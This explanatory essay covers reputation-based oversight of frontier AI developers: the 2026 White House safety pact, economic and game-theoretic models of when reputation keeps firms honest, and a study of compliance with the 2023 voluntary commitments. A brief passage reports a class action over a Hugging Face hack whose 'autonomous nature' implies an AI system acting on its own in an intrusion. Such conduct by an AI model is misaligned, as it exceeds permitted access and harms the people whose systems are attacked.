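# Trust and reputation as a means of overseeing AI developers, and where it fails

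## Oversight by trust and reputation, and why AI developers are subject to it

Oversight by trust and reputation is a way of influencing what a company does without legal compulsion. The company makes public promises about its conduct, outsiders watch whether it keeps them, and customers, investors, employees and governments deal with it on better or worse terms depending on what they learn. Much of the oversight of artificial intelligence (AI) companies works this way. It applies mainly to frontier developers, the companies that build the most capable general-purpose models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. In the United States it is also official policy. On 29 September 2026 six companies signed a safety pact with President Trump, and Duball reported in *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments* that the country would keep to a "self-regulatory framework".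 The signatories announced no means of enforcing the pact.

### Reputation, institutional trust and voluntary commitments

A company's reputation is what others expect of it based on its record. Economists also use the word for the monetary value of the better terms a company gets because people trust it, such as higher prices, cheaper loans, or recruits who turn down a rival's offer. The people and firms who can change those terms are the company's counterparties. For an AI developer, they include the businesses that pay for its models, the investors who finance its data centres, its chip suppliers and its research staff.

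Institutional trust means relying on an organisation to check conduct that one cannot check oneself. A shareholder who accepts a company's accounts because an auditor signed them has this kind of trust in the auditor. *Filling gaps in trustworthy development of AI* (Avin, Belfield and colleagues, 2021) separates trust in a technology, which rests mainly on competence and reliability, from trust in people and institutions, which also rests on motives and integrity. A customer may find a chatbot reliable but doubt that its maker would delay a profitable release because of a worrying test result.

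A voluntary commitment is a public promise that a company makes about its conduct without being legally required to. The company usually has a large say in the wording and can often change it later.

Oversight by reputation differs from licensing, inspection and liability. Under a licensing regime, a company needs an authority's permission to act and can lose that permission. Inspection gives officials a legal right to enter premises and demand records. Under liability, a court orders the company to compensate the people it has harmed. Where reputation is the only check, a developer can release a model without asking anyone, outsiders see only what it discloses and what leaks, and each counterparty decides alone whether to respond.

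Most industries that people trust with their lives combine these methods. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of flying, where passengers board a plane because technologies, norms, laws and institutions support its safety, not because the manufacturer ran a publicity campaign about it. The laws covering frontier AI are limited, and the industry's view of regulation has changed. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, proposed a federal licensing regime for frontier models to the US Senate in May 2023. At another hearing two years later, he warned that requiring government approval before release would be "disastrous". *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, a survey by ITU, the United Nations agency for telecommunications, records this reversal.

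AI developers can be held liable for harm, but the extent of that liability is still unclear. OpenAI faces a class action over a hack of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models. Duball reports that the plaintiffs argue the autonomous nature of the incident does not excuse the company. In the prospectus for its public share offering, Anthropic warned investors of "significant and unpredictable legal claims" and said it was unclear which laws might apply to harms from chatbots. Until courts or legislatures settle these questions, oversight of AI developers depends more on reputation than oversight in aviation does, where regulators share the work.

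### The reputation loop

A company promises to behave in a certain way, and others judge what they can see of its conduct against that promise. Those who deal with the company stay or buy more if they approve, and may leave, pay less or ask for guarantees if they don't. The company notices the effect on its sales, hiring or standing with officials, and adjusts. Supporters of this method mostly count on deterrence, since a company that can foresee these consequences may behave well from the outset.

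Trump appealed to this kind of oversight when he announced the September pact. He told reporters, "If something goes wrong, their companies are at stake," and added that the companies would be "policing each other" (Scribner, Mills and Curi, 2026, *Trump, top AI leaders agree to voluntary "accord" on AI standards*). His argument depends on people finding out when something goes wrong, tracing it to the right company, and caring enough to take their business elsewhere.

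Online marketplaces offer a small version of the loop that economists can measure. On eBay, buyers rate sellers and later buyers can read the ratings. *The value of reputation on eBay* (Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues, 2006) reports the first randomised field experiment on such a system. An established dealer with a high rating sold matched pairs of lots of vintage postcards under his regular name and under new names that he also operated. Buyers were willing to pay the established identity more, by 8.1% of the selling price. On a $50 lot, that is a premium of about $4, which the dealer had earned by past conduct and could lose by cheating.

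A bad rating also reduces sales. Cabral and Hortacsu (2010), in *The Dynamics of Seller Reputation*, followed eBay sellers and found that when a seller received a first negative rating, sales went from growing 5% a week to shrinking 8% a week. If those rates held for ten weeks, a seller with a clean record would sell 63% more than at the start, and a seller with the negative rating 57% less. Later negative ratings arrived 25% faster than the first and had far less effect on sales.

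Even on eBay, reputation does not always discipline sellers. In a second experiment, described in the working-paper version of their study, Resnick, Zeckhauser and colleagues (2003) found that one or two negative ratings had no effect on the prices new sellers obtained. The result surprised them because these sellers had few good ratings to offset the bad ones. Sellers can also work around the system. In an earlier working paper on the same eBay data, Cabral and Hortacsu (2004) argued that sellers with poor records are more likely to leave and may return under a new name, while better sellers can gain by "buying" a reputation, collecting favourable ratings as purchasers before they sell much.

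A frontier developer cannot easily start again under another name, because its staff, data centres and contracts tie it to the old one. In that respect, reputation should constrain it more than it constrains a postcard seller on eBay. But a developer's conduct is much harder to observe. A postcard buyer can open the envelope and check whether the seller told the truth, whereas the buyer of an AI service sees the model's answers but not the tests the developer ran before release, the results it found troubling, or the tests it skipped. There is also no platform that collects a rating after every transaction. For reputation to work as oversight of AI developers, somebody has to produce the information that eBay's buyers routinely provide.

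### Safety frameworks, system cards and outside evaluators

Much of that information comes from the developers. A safety framework is a developer's published rules for testing its models and for responding if they prove dangerous. A typical framework names abilities that would worry the company, such as giving real help to someone who wants to build a biological weapon, or breaking into computer networks without human guidance. For each ability, it sets a threshold, describes how the company will test for it, and lists the safeguards required once a model reaches the threshold, which may include keeping the model from the public.

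A system card, which many companies call a "model card", is a document that a developer publishes with a particular model. It reports what the model can do, which tests the company ran, what the results were, and which safeguards the company added. A reader can compare the card with the framework to check whether the company ran the tests it had promised. ITU says the usefulness of both documents depends on the quality and completeness of what companies put in them. It also notes calls for standard metrics, without which a reader cannot easily compare different companies' cards.

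Outside evaluators test models without being employed by the developer. Some belong to nonprofit research groups such as METR, some to government bodies such as Britain's AI Security Institute, and others to universities. A developer may negotiate an agreement to give them access before release, or they may test the public version. ITU finds that they often struggle with a young reporting culture, limited infrastructure, and weak legal and technical protection for researchers. Their access also tends to depend on the developer's consent. Developers who signed the *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government.nl, 2026) in November 2026 agreed to support independent evaluation "where appropriate and proportionate to the risk".

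In the loop, the framework is the company's promise and the system card is its account of how it acted. Evaluators supply the observations that don't come from the company.

### The case for relying on promises

Supporters of this arrangement point first to the slow pace of legislation. The US Congress is at an impasse over AI, and House Speaker Mike Johnson told reporters in September 2026 that advances in technology had "rendered obsolete" the principles and legislative solutions in an earlier report by the House AI task force, according to Duball. A company can revise its testing rules in weeks, while a statute that names particular tests or thresholds may be out of date before it takes effect. Shri Narayanan, an engineering professor at the University of Southern California, defended the September pact on related grounds, describing it as a balance between regulation and the freedom that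 innovation needs, including innovation in safety (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*).

Another reason is that developers know more about their systems than officials do. The developer has the model, the training records and the engineers who built it. Officials have few people who could examine such a system without help; Trump told reporters it was "very hard" to have somebody come in and "get into these models". Avin and colleagues observe that there are often no technical standards for showing that a system meets ethical principles, so experts have to evaluate each system in the setting where people build and use it. Many of those experts work for developers.

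Outsiders can also hold a company to its promises. Brundage and colleagues regard codes of ethics as "far from sufficient", since they tend to be abstract and nobody reliably enforces them. But they still find codes useful, because a developer that publishes one concedes that the code's criteria are a fair basis for judging its behaviour. Shareholders, employees and campaigners can then argue about whether the company kept its word, without first having to establish what it should have promised. Johnson made the same point about the September pact, saying that it "sets forth expectations".

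Finally, a voluntary scheme may lead to a law. The pact states that "it may make sense to codify these steps" over time, and Mark Zuckerberg of Meta called it "a start". *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution* (Londono, 2026), written for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, describes the pact as "in many ways a positive step" towards a standard of self-regulation, but finds that other questions of frontier AI governance remain open.

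The argument from speed is strong against detailed technical rules, but weaker against a law that leaves the details to companies and requires them to disclose and to tell the truth. The argument from knowledge has a weakness too, because the knowledge gap that makes developers the best judges of their models also makes it hard for anyone else to tell whether they judged honestly. Robin Jia, a computer scientist at the same university as Narayanan, questioned putting "so much faith in self-policing" after the recent hacking incidents. ITU concludes more bluntly from research on AI governance that voluntary codes rarely produce meaningful accountability without external audits or sanctions. Part of its evidence is work on 84 sets of AI ethics principles, which are much vaguer than a modern safety framework, so the finding may not fully apply to such frameworks. Still, it suggests that the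 outcome depends more on later checking than on the promise itself.

### Proposals for promises that outsiders can check

Researchers were working on how to check AI developers' claims well before the release of ChatGPT in 2022. In a report that grew out of an April 2019 workshop, Brundage and 58 co-authors, several of them at OpenAI and Google, complained that companies had adopted ethics principles that weren't binding, and that outsiders could not tell whether a developer's actions matched them. They proposed that developers make verifiable claims, which they define as falsifiable statements whose likelihood can be assessed with evidence and arguments. "An outside team tested this model for two weeks before release, and here is its report" is a verifiable claim, but "We take safety seriously" is not, because no observation would count against it. In their usage, a developer earns trust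 by giving evidence for its claims, and is trustworthy if it does so routinely.

The report sorts the means of producing such evidence into three groups:

- Institutional mechanisms change people's incentives or make their conduct visible. They include audits by third parties, "red team" exercises in which specialists attack a system to find its weaknesses, rewards for outsiders who report flaws, and the sharing of information about accidents.
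- Software mechanisms include audit trails, which are records of how a company built and ran a system, and techniques for interpreting a model's outputs.
- Hardware mechanisms include secure chips and precise measurement of the computing power that a project consumes.

Auditing matters most for the loop because developers have fair reasons to keep some things private, such as trade secrets, personal data and details that could help criminals, but can also use those reasons to avoid scrutiny. An auditor can see the private material and tell the public whether the company's claims are accurate. Brundage and colleagues sketched several possible forms, including a body with government-backed powers to punish, private expert organisations, and internal audits whose results the company partly publishes. They did not choose among these but recommended a task force to study how to conduct and pay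 for audits. They also warned that verification alone would not ensure responsible development, because some important claims are hard to check and governments and standards bodies still have to align developers' incentives with the public interest.

Avin and colleagues, including several authors of the earlier proposals, updated them in *Science* in December 2021. They wanted an environment in which developers "can earn trust – if they are trustworthy", and they listed who would act on better information: users choosing products, employees, investors, people seeking legal redress, and the governance regimes then emerging. They argued that developers must follow good practice and be seen to follow it, and that audits help only if people trust the auditors and failing an audit has meaningful consequences. They also noted that concern for reputation can discourage candour, because a developer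 that reports an accident in its own system damages its name and has little reason to do so while rivals may stay silent. They suggested that developers report accidents anonymously to a trusted third party until regulation makes sharing compulsory.

The September 2026 pact adopts one of these ideas, the external auditor, but has no announced equivalent of the consequences that Avin and colleagues thought necessary.

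### A short chronology

- By 2019 more than 80 organisations had published principles for ethical AI, with Google, Microsoft and OpenAI among them.
- In July 2023 seven US companies gave the Biden White House voluntary commitments on testing, security and public reporting.
- In May 2024, at a summit in Seoul, 16 companies from several countries promised to publish safety frameworks.
- In 2025 the first binding transparency rules for frontier developers arrived, as the European Union's AI Act began to apply to general-purpose models in August and California enacted its law SB 53 in September.
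- On 29 September 2026 Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns the developer xAI, signed the White House's Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities; in December they agreed to hire their auditors by the end of the year, though Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, found no date by which the auditors must finish their work.

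## When the fear of losing trust keeps a company honest

The force of the September 2026 pact depends on what each signatory expects to lose if people stop trusting it. In the early 1980s, economists worked out when such a loss is large enough to keep a seller honest. That depends on how much the seller saves by cheating, how likely others are to notice, how much business it would then lose, and how much it cares about the future.

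### The extra profit that trust earns

In *The Role of Market Forces in Assuring Contractual Performance*, Klein and Leffler (1981) asked whether sellers would keep their promises about quality if no court enforced them. They assumed that managers care only about wealth and that buyers cannot judge quality before they pay. They also assumed that buyers freely share what they learn, so a firm that cheats one customer loses all its customers in the next period.

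Even with such perfect communication, sellers cheat if competition has pushed the price down to the cost of production. A seller who would make no profit on future sales loses nothing when those sales disappear, but gains now by cheating. Buyers who understand this refuse to pay for quality they cannot check, so nobody supplies the better product.

When the price includes a premium over cost, an honest seller earns extra profit every year, and a seller who cheats gives up all of it from then on. Klein and Leffler compare the premium to "protection money" that consumers pay to make the seller perform. Honesty is more profitable if the future profit, valued in today's money, exceeds the one-off gain from cheating. The eBay postcard dealer's premium is a small example.

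Extra profit attracts competitors, who spend much of that profit on things that lose their value if the firm loses its good name, such as advertising, a logo or fittings made for one shop. This spending works like collateral, because a firm that cheats loses it. An AI developer's brand is a good example. Its data centres are a weaker one, because another company could rent the chips.

Shapiro (1983), in *Premiums for High Quality Products as Returns to Reputations*, added that the premium repays a firm for building its reputation, since a newcomer has to sell good products at the price of poor ones until buyers learn their quality. The working-paper version, Shapiro (1980), *Premiums for High Quality Products as Rents to Reputation*, derives the smallest premium that keeps a firm from "milking" its reputation by charging for quality it no longer supplies. That premium is the interest rate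 times what the firm would save by cutting quality to the minimum. At 10% interest, a company that could save $60 million by cutting corners stays honest only if its reputation brings in at least $6 million a year.

The minimum in this formula may be a legal standard. Raising that standard leaves a firm less to gain by cheating, so a smaller premium is enough to keep the firm honest. In Shapiro's model, regulation therefore makes reputation work better, although a higher standard also removes cheap products that some buyers would have preferred.

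### The condition for keeping a promise

The same reasoning applies to a single safety promise. Suppose an AI developer has promised to run a certain test before each release and is deciding whether to skip it once. Its choice depends on five quantities:

- c is what the company saves by skipping the test.
- q is the detection probability, the chance that the breach becomes known to those who could punish it.
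- R is the yearly profit that depends on trust, including the value of cheaper capital and easier hiring.
- s is the share of R that the company loses every year, starting next year, if people find out.
- δ (delta) is what a dollar next year is worth to the company today, a number between 0 and 1.

If people find out, the company loses s·R next year, which is worth δ·s·R today. The same loss a year later is worth δ²·s·R today, and so on. The sum δ + δ² + δ³ + … equals δ/(1−δ), so detection costs s·R·δ/(1−δ) in total. Since detection happens only with probability q, keeping the promise pays if

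c ≤ q·s·R·δ/(1−δ)

The table applies this condition to a company with R = 100 and c = 60, in millions of dollars.

| Value of next year's dollar (δ) | Share of profit lost (s) | Total cost of detection | Lowest q at which honesty pays |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 1 | 900 | 0.067 |
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 180 | 0.33 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 100 | 0.6 |
| 0.5 | 0.2 | 20 | None |

A patient company that would lose all its trust-dependent profit if caught keeps its promise even if outsiders would discover only one breach in fifteen. If it would lose only a fifth of that profit, they have to discover one in three. An impatient company that would lose a fifth skips the promised test even when it is certain to be caught, because getting caught would cost it 20 and the test costs 60. The chance of discovery (q) and the share of profit lost (s) have to be estimated from evidence for real safety promises, and the condition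 shows that both are needed to predict whether a company will keep its promise.

If detection is certain and the loss is total, the condition reduces to Shapiro's formula, because δ/(1−δ) is one divided by the interest rate. The working paper also covers uncertain detection, where halving the chance that buyers observe the true quality doubles the premium needed. Shapiro names safety features among the attributes that buyers may find hard to detect even after purchase.

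Slow detection also weakens the incentive to be honest, because a company that skips the test every year collects the saving several times before anyone notices. Consider a company that saves 60 a year, values a dollar next year at 90 cents today, and will certainly lose all its trust-dependent profit once buyers find out. That profit must be at least 6.7 a year to deter the company if buyers find out after one year, and about 22 if they take three. Shapiro (1982) concluded in *Consumer Information, Product Quality, and Seller Reputation* that reputations work only imperfectly because they reward good quality with a lag.

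Laws can change the result by lowering c or raising the penalty. If a law with reliable inspectors already made the company do two-thirds of the test, skipping the rest would save only 20, and the detection probability needed in the table's second row would fall from 0.33 to 0.11. A fine adds to what the company loses if it is caught. For the impatient company in the last row, a fine worth 160 in today's money would make honesty pay at a detection probability of one in three.

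### How a race changes the incentives

Klein and Leffler point out that their mechanism fails if everyone knows when a firm will stop trading. In its final year the firm has no future sales to lose, so it cheats, and customers who foresee this refuse to pay for quality. The firm then has nothing to lose by cheating the year before either, and the same reasoning applies to every earlier year. If customers know the firm will close but not when, a price premium can still keep it honest.

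A race between AI developers can have a similar effect. Suppose a company's leaders believe that the first developer to build a much stronger system will gain a decisive lead. They think customers and governments will have to deal with the winner whatever its record, and the losers may have little business left to protect. They would then expect today's reputation to affect profits only until the race ends. If the company values next year's dollar at 0.9 of today's and expects a 44% chance each year that the race will end, its effective δ is 0.9 × 0.56, or about 0.5. This moves the company from the upper half of the table to the lower half.

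The race also raises c. A company that skips a month of testing saves the cost of the tests, but in a race it also benefits from releasing its model a month earlier, which may be worth far more. If c doubles to 120, a patient company that would lose a fifth of its trust-dependent profit stays honest only if q is at least 0.67. An impatient company skips the test even if it is certain to be caught and lose all that profit, because the total loss is only 100.

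In *Trust AI Regulation?*, Alalawi, Bova and colleagues (2024) write that AI laboratories already appear to put staying at the frontier ahead of safety research, as earlier game-theoretic models of technology races predicted. They add that even relatively safety-minded laboratories cannot be expected to choose the best trade-off between the two. This is their interpretation of the industry, not a result of their own model, which does not include racing.

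Competition can also strengthen the incentive to be honest. A developer that needs new investors every year to stay in the race would suffer a large, immediate loss if it lost their trust, because it could lose the race. Expected growth also strengthens the incentive, as Klein and Leffler note, because a growing firm has more future profit at stake. If trust-dependent profit grows by 5% a year, the detection probability needed in the table's second row falls from 0.33 to 0.17. A race weakens honesty most when company leaders expect it to end soon and expect the winner to no longer need trust. They may be wrong about both, but they will act on what they believe.

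### Why reputations fade when conduct is hard to see

Evidence of a breach is often more ambiguous than this section has assumed so far. A model might misbehave slightly more than expected, for example, which could also happen to a careful company through bad luck. *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) proves that when evidence is noisy in this way, a player cannot permanently keep a reputation for behaviour that the player would abandon if there were only one encounter.

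In Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson's model, one long-lived player deals with a succession of short-lived ones. The long-lived player is either a committed type, who always acts the same way, or a normal type, who does whatever pays best over time. Its reputation is how likely the others think it is to be the committed type. The 2003 working-paper version includes an example that can be read as a firm and its customers. If customers trust the firm, it earns 2 by being careful and 3 by being careless. If they don't, it earns 0 by being careful and 1 by being careless. Carelessness always earns the firm one unit more today, so only the prospect of future trust can make it careful.

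If customers could see everything a company did, one careless act would reveal that it is careful only when that serves its interests. That could end their trust for good, and fear of this could keep the company careful indefinitely. When the evidence is noisy, a bad signal doesn't prove carelessness. Suppose a careful company produces a good signal 90% of the time and a careless one 70% of the time. After one bad signal, customers who were 50% sure that a company is careful drop to 25%, but customers who were 99% sure drop only to 97%. The company with the better reputation therefore loses less trust.

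That tempts the company to lapse again, and the lapses add up. If the trusted company in this example became permanently careless, customers would need an average of about thirty signals to go from 99% confidence in it to even odds. In the long run, customers almost surely learn which type of company they face, and the reputation disappears.

The theorem describes the eventual outcome but not its timing. Cripps and colleagues accept an earlier result that a patient player can profit from its reputation almost as much as if it could bind itself, at least when its payoffs are averaged from the start of the game. They also suggest that reputations might last if something keeps renewing the uncertainty about the player's type. A new owner or chief executive could do this for a company, since customers would have reason to start watching closely again. An AI developer could therefore benefit from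 its good reputation for years, but the model gives customers no reason to relax just because the developer's record has been clean so far.

Reputation can also work between strangers. A bank choosing an AI supplier may never have dealt with any of the candidates and may rely on what others say about them. Biologists study a similar process called indirect reciprocity, in which someone who helps another person later receives help from a third who knows about it. In *Evolution of indirect reciprocity by image scoring*, Nowak and Sigmund (1998) used simulations and mathematical models to show that natural selection favours such helping only if the probability of knowing the other person's "image", or record, exceeds the giver's loss divided by the recipient's gain. If the giver loses 1 and the recipient gains 4, people must know each other's records more than a quarter of the time.

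The condition for honesty has the same form as the one for indirect reciprocity. The detection probability q must be at least c divided by what the company would lose if it were caught. Unlike participants in indirect reciprocity, who may give help one day and need it the next, AI companies and their customers keep fixed roles, and customers watch the company only if watching benefits them.

### Users who stop checking

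Klein and Leffler assumed that customers learn about cheating for free. *Trust or Check?* (Bashir, Song and colleagues, 2026) instead assumes that each check on an AI system lowers the user's payoff, and it defines trust as checking less often. It uses evolutionary game theory, in which players tend to copy the strategies that earn most, so those strategies spread through the population.

Users and developers in this model meet for a number of rounds. A developer does either safe work, which costs extra, or unsafe work, which may bring a penalty from an outside institution. Users follow one of five strategies:

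- Some always use the system and never check it.
- Some never use it.
- Some check every round and stop using the system after they see unsafe work.
- Some begin in the same way, but check only occasionally after several safe rounds in a row.
- Some also begin by checking every round, but after several unsafe rounds they stay away and look again only occasionally.

In this example, a developer earns 4 when someone uses its system, spends 1 on safety and faces a penalty of 0.5 for unsafe work. A user gains 4 from a safe system, and loses 0.8 from an unsafe one and 0.1 for each check. The relationship lasts ten rounds. The table gives average payoffs per round for three of the five strategies.

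| User's strategy | User, safe work | Developer, safe work | User, unsafe work | Developer, unsafe work |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always use, never check | 4 | 3 | −0.8 | 3.5 |
| Check every round | 3.9 | 3 | −0.18 | 0.35 |
| Never use | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |

When users never check, a developer earns 3.5 from unsafe work and 3 from safe work. Unsafe work earns only 0.35 from users who check every round, because they leave after the first of the ten rounds. In a population with only these two kinds of user, unsafe work earns more than safe work once over 84% of users never check. At these payoffs, if one user in six checks every round, the developer does better to work safely, which protects the other users too.

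The number of vigilant users doesn't stay that high. When developers do safe work, a user who never checks earns 4 and a user who checks every round earns 3.9. However small the difference, the user who never checks does better, so others copy that habit. Checking also looks pointless then, because it never finds unsafe work. Once few users check, developers can profit from unsafe work, and users then have to start checking again or leave.

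Bashir and colleagues found three simple outcomes in which the populations can settle:

- Users stay away and developers do unsafe work. This is stable if an unsafe system leaves users worse off than no system.
- Users adopt unsafe systems. This is stable if even an unsafe system benefits them and the penalty is smaller than the cost of safety.
- Users adopt safe systems. This is stable only if the penalty is larger than the cost of safety.

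Users don't check on developers in any of the three outcomes, so in the safe one, only the penalty keeps developers honest. This matters for voluntary oversight because, if no outside body imposes a penalty larger than the cost of safety, the model has no stable state in which all developers do safe work and all users rely on them.

In simulations with a penalty of 0.1 and a safety cost of 0.5, the results were somewhat better when checks cost little, with developers moving quickly to safe work. When a check cost 0.5, an eighth of the user's benefit from a safe system, safe and unsafe periods alternated. At a cost of 1, users stopped checking, developers exploited them, and adoption collapsed.

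The team then simulated 100 users and 100 developers who learned by trial and error instead of imitation. Safe work persisted at a checking cost of 1, because a minority of users still checked occasionally, but it disappeared when the cost reached 2. When users and developers experimented at random more often, 56% of developers still did safe work at that cost. Occasional checks made regardless of their immediate payoff can therefore protect users who don't check. A public evaluator with a fixed budget could make these checks, since it would keep testing after a run of good results.

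Bashir and colleagues draw a similar conclusion and recommend standardised documentation, accessible audits and independent evaluations, all of which make checking easier. But their model assumes that a user who checks always learns whether the work was safe, which no customer of a real AI developer can count on. The penalty also applies to unsafe developers whose users never check, so someone else must be detecting them.

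### Regulators and journalists as checkers

Users could leave the checking to a specialist, but the specialist also needs a reason to do it well. Alalawi and colleagues added regulators to the game, which can include private audit firms that enforce rules on a government's behalf. A regulator receives funding when users adopt AI. It can spend money on enforcing the rules or keep it, and punishing an unsafe developer costs extra.

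In the basic version of this game, regulators always do better by not spending money on oversight. They receive the same funding either way, because users cannot tell a diligent regulator from an idle one. Harsher punishments for developers make no difference, since no regulator imposes them. Users then adopt unsafe AI if it still brings them some benefit, and otherwise avoid AI altogether.

Alalawi and colleagues tried two remedies. In one, the government rewards regulators only when they catch unsafe developers. This can start a cycle. Regulators enforce the rules and developers comply, but regulators then have nobody to catch, so they lose the reward and stop enforcing, and unsafe work returns.

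In the other remedy, users know each regulator's reputation and trust AI only where the regulator has a good one. A regulator that doesn't enforce the rules then loses its funding. With funding of 4 and an enforcement cost of 0.5, a regulator gains 3.5 by enforcing once users trust it and developers comply. In simulations with these values, populations moved to safe development and widespread trust. When enforcement cost 5, the regulator lost money by enforcing, and users' knowledge of its reputation was no longer enough to produce this outcome. High enforcement costs are plausible for frontier AI, according to the paper, because evaluators need large amounts of computing power and compete with developers for the same experts.

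Conditional trust works here because users know which regulators are diligent. The model assumes this knowledge, although judging a regulator may be as hard as judging a developer. Alalawi and colleagues suggest that academics and commentators could inform the public about regulators' performance, but the public would then depend on the reliability of those academics and commentators too.

*Can Media Act as a Soft Regulator of Safe AI Development?* (Correia da Fonseca, Fernandes and colleagues, 2025) examines media scrutiny of AI developers in the absence of formal regulators. One of its examples is Google's AI search feature, which suggested adding glue to pizza sauce in May 2024. Google adjusted the feature after the answer spread on social media and then in the press. Another example is a set of contract clauses that stopped departing OpenAI employees from criticising the company. Unlike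 the search answer, the clauses were not on public view, and they came to light only because a Vox journalist investigated. OpenAI later removed them.

Users in this model can adopt AI unconditionally, refuse it, or follow one of two kinds of media. A good outlet investigates developers and usually judges them correctly, but its readers pay for the information. A bad outlet is free, and its recommendations are no more accurate than a coin toss. Developers know that coverage affects how many people use their products.

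The good outlet has to be accurate enough that the users a developer gains by being safe are worth more than safety costs. If the outlet is right 90% of the time and every user follows it, a safe developer wins 90% of users and an unsafe one 10%. At a gain of 0.4 per user, that difference of 80 percentage points makes safety worth 0.32 to the developer. If the outlet is right only 60% of the time, safety is worth 0.08, and a developer for whom it costs 0.1 is better off being unsafe. The incentive to be safe therefore depends on how far the outlet's accuracy exceeds 50%, the accuracy of a coin toss. In the full simulation, where not everyone follows the good outlet, cooperation broke down once safety cost more than about 0.25.

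As in the model of users who check for themselves, checking declined once it worked. Accurate reporting encouraged safe development, so users stopped paying for the reporting and adopted everything. Unsafe developers then returned until good journalism became valuable again. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues also tried more than a million starting mixes of strategies. In 38.6% of them, all developers ended up doing unsafe work and all users refused to adopt. In one pair of runs, a population that began with half its developers doing safe work kept cycling, while one that began with 45% collapsed into this state. When the researchers added occasional random changes of strategy, populations could escape it, so the collapse may be less permanent than it appears.

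These results depend on how the players make decisions. Buscemi, Proverbio and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLMs trust AI regulation?*, replayed the game of users, developers and regulators with AI language models in all three roles. They described the payoffs to the models in words and compared the models' choices with the theory's predictions. The models were generally less trusting and less cooperative than predicted, and OpenAI's GPT-4o was more optimistic than Mistral Large, from the French company Mistral. Making users' trust depend on the regulator's reputation, the most successful remedy in the original study, sometimes led developers and regulators to behave worse. Language models are a doubtful substitute for companies and officials, so this experiment doesn't refute the theory, but it does show that the remedy can fail when players don't simply copy the strategy with the highest payoff.

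### What the models assume and leave out

The numbers in these models are illustrative. For example, the finding that one vigilant user in six is enough assumes a penalty of 0.5 and a safety cost of 1. With a penalty of 0.9, one in 28 would be enough. The models cannot establish how many customers need to check a real developer, but they show which changes help, such as easier checks, more accurate information and larger penalties.

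The evolutionary models also describe large populations of similar players who meet at random and copy one another, but the frontier developers are a handful of very different companies. A single executive's decision can change a company's course, and a few large customers may matter more than millions of small ones. A cycle that appears over thousands of simulated encounters may never have time to develop among six companies.

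Users in the models deal with whichever developer they happen to meet and cannot switch to a safer one, which Alalawi and colleagues name as a limitation of their work. Letting users choose could make honesty more profitable, because a safe developer would gain the customers that an unsafe one lost. But competition between developers could also start a race, with the effects on δ and c described above. Finding out which effect is stronger would require a model that includes both.

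The theories may also be too pessimistic about people. Klein and Leffler assumed managers who place no value on honesty, to see what market forces could achieve alone. But an AI company also employs people who care about safety for its own sake, and some of them would refuse to skip a test even if skipping it were profitable. A company with such employees will keep its promises more often than the condition predicts. The condition is most useful for judging what happens when conscience and profit conflict and the company puts profit first.

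The most serious omission is harm to third parties. Correia da Fonseca and colleagues restrict safety to the immediate user and leave out society-wide effects, such as biased decisions that harm minority groups. The other models also include only the user's gains and losses. If a customer's AI system works well but helps someone else attack a hospital, the customer is unharmed and may have little reason to leave. The share of profit at stake, s, could then be close to zero, and spending money to prevent the attack would not pay off for the developer even if detection were certain.

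## Voluntary commitments: joining them, keeping them and rewriting them

The condition for honesty assumes that a promise already exists. In practice, an AI developer chooses whether to make one and can usually rewrite it later. A company that expects a test to be expensive can decline to promise it, word the promise loosely enough to cover almost anything, or withdraw the promise once the cost becomes clear. None of these is a breach, so better detection would not prevent them.

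### The White House commitments of 2023

Companies signed the Biden White House's voluntary commitments in three rounds. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI signed in July 2023. Eight more, including IBM, Nvidia and Palantir, signed in September 2023, and Apple signed in July 2024. All of them made essentially the same eight commitments, which covered only future models. For the first seven signatories, that meant models more powerful than any then on the market.

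The White House set up no way of monitoring what the companies did next. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) carried out the first comprehensive check. They split the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators taken from the original wording, and searched for what each of the 16 companies had published by the end of 2024. Two researchers separately scored every company on every indicator, 480 judgements in all. They agreed on 76%, and the whole team settled the rest.

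The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest, at 83% (25 of the 30 indicators), followed by Anthropic (80%), Google (77%) and Microsoft (73%). Apple scored lowest, at 13% (four indicators). Scores also varied widely between commitments.

| Commitment | Average score | Companies with no points (of 16) |
|---|---|---|
| Marking AI-made audio and images | 92% | 1 |
| Public reporting on models | 64% | 0 |
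| Research on risks to society | 55% | 0 |
| Sharing information about risks | 53% | 0 |
| Red-teaming | 35% | 6 |
| Work on society's greatest challenges | 35% | 5 |
| Rewards for outsiders who report flaws | 34% | 8 |
| Security of model weights | 17% | 11 |

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and a thief who copies them can run the model without the developer's safeguards. The paper's abstract gives the average score for the commitment to protect them as 17%, but one of its tables gives 23%, because Palantir has full marks in the table but is listed in the text among the 11 companies with none. The score for marking content is high partly because companies that make no audio or image models received the points automatically. The eight companies that do make such models averaged 84%.

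A zero in this study means that the researchers found no public document showing that the company had done what the indicator describes. The company may still have kept its word, because only the commitment on public reporting required companies to publish anything. A company may also have good security reasons for not describing how it guards its weights, and some signatories hardly develop models and have few weights to guard.

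A point doesn't prove good conduct either, because the researchers relied on what companies published about themselves and gave credit for meeting a minimum standard. Meta's partnerships with two child-safety organisations earned it the point for protecting children, although the encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation. In other cases the researchers rejected a company's own account. Salesforce, for example, cited its rewards programme for people who find security flaws, but didn't specify that the programme covered its AI systems.

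The scores therefore measure disclosure better than they measure compliance. Disclosure still affects the detection probability, because an outsider cannot distinguish a company that protects its weights in secret from one that neglects them. The commitments gave the careful company no reason to show outsiders that it was protecting its weights.

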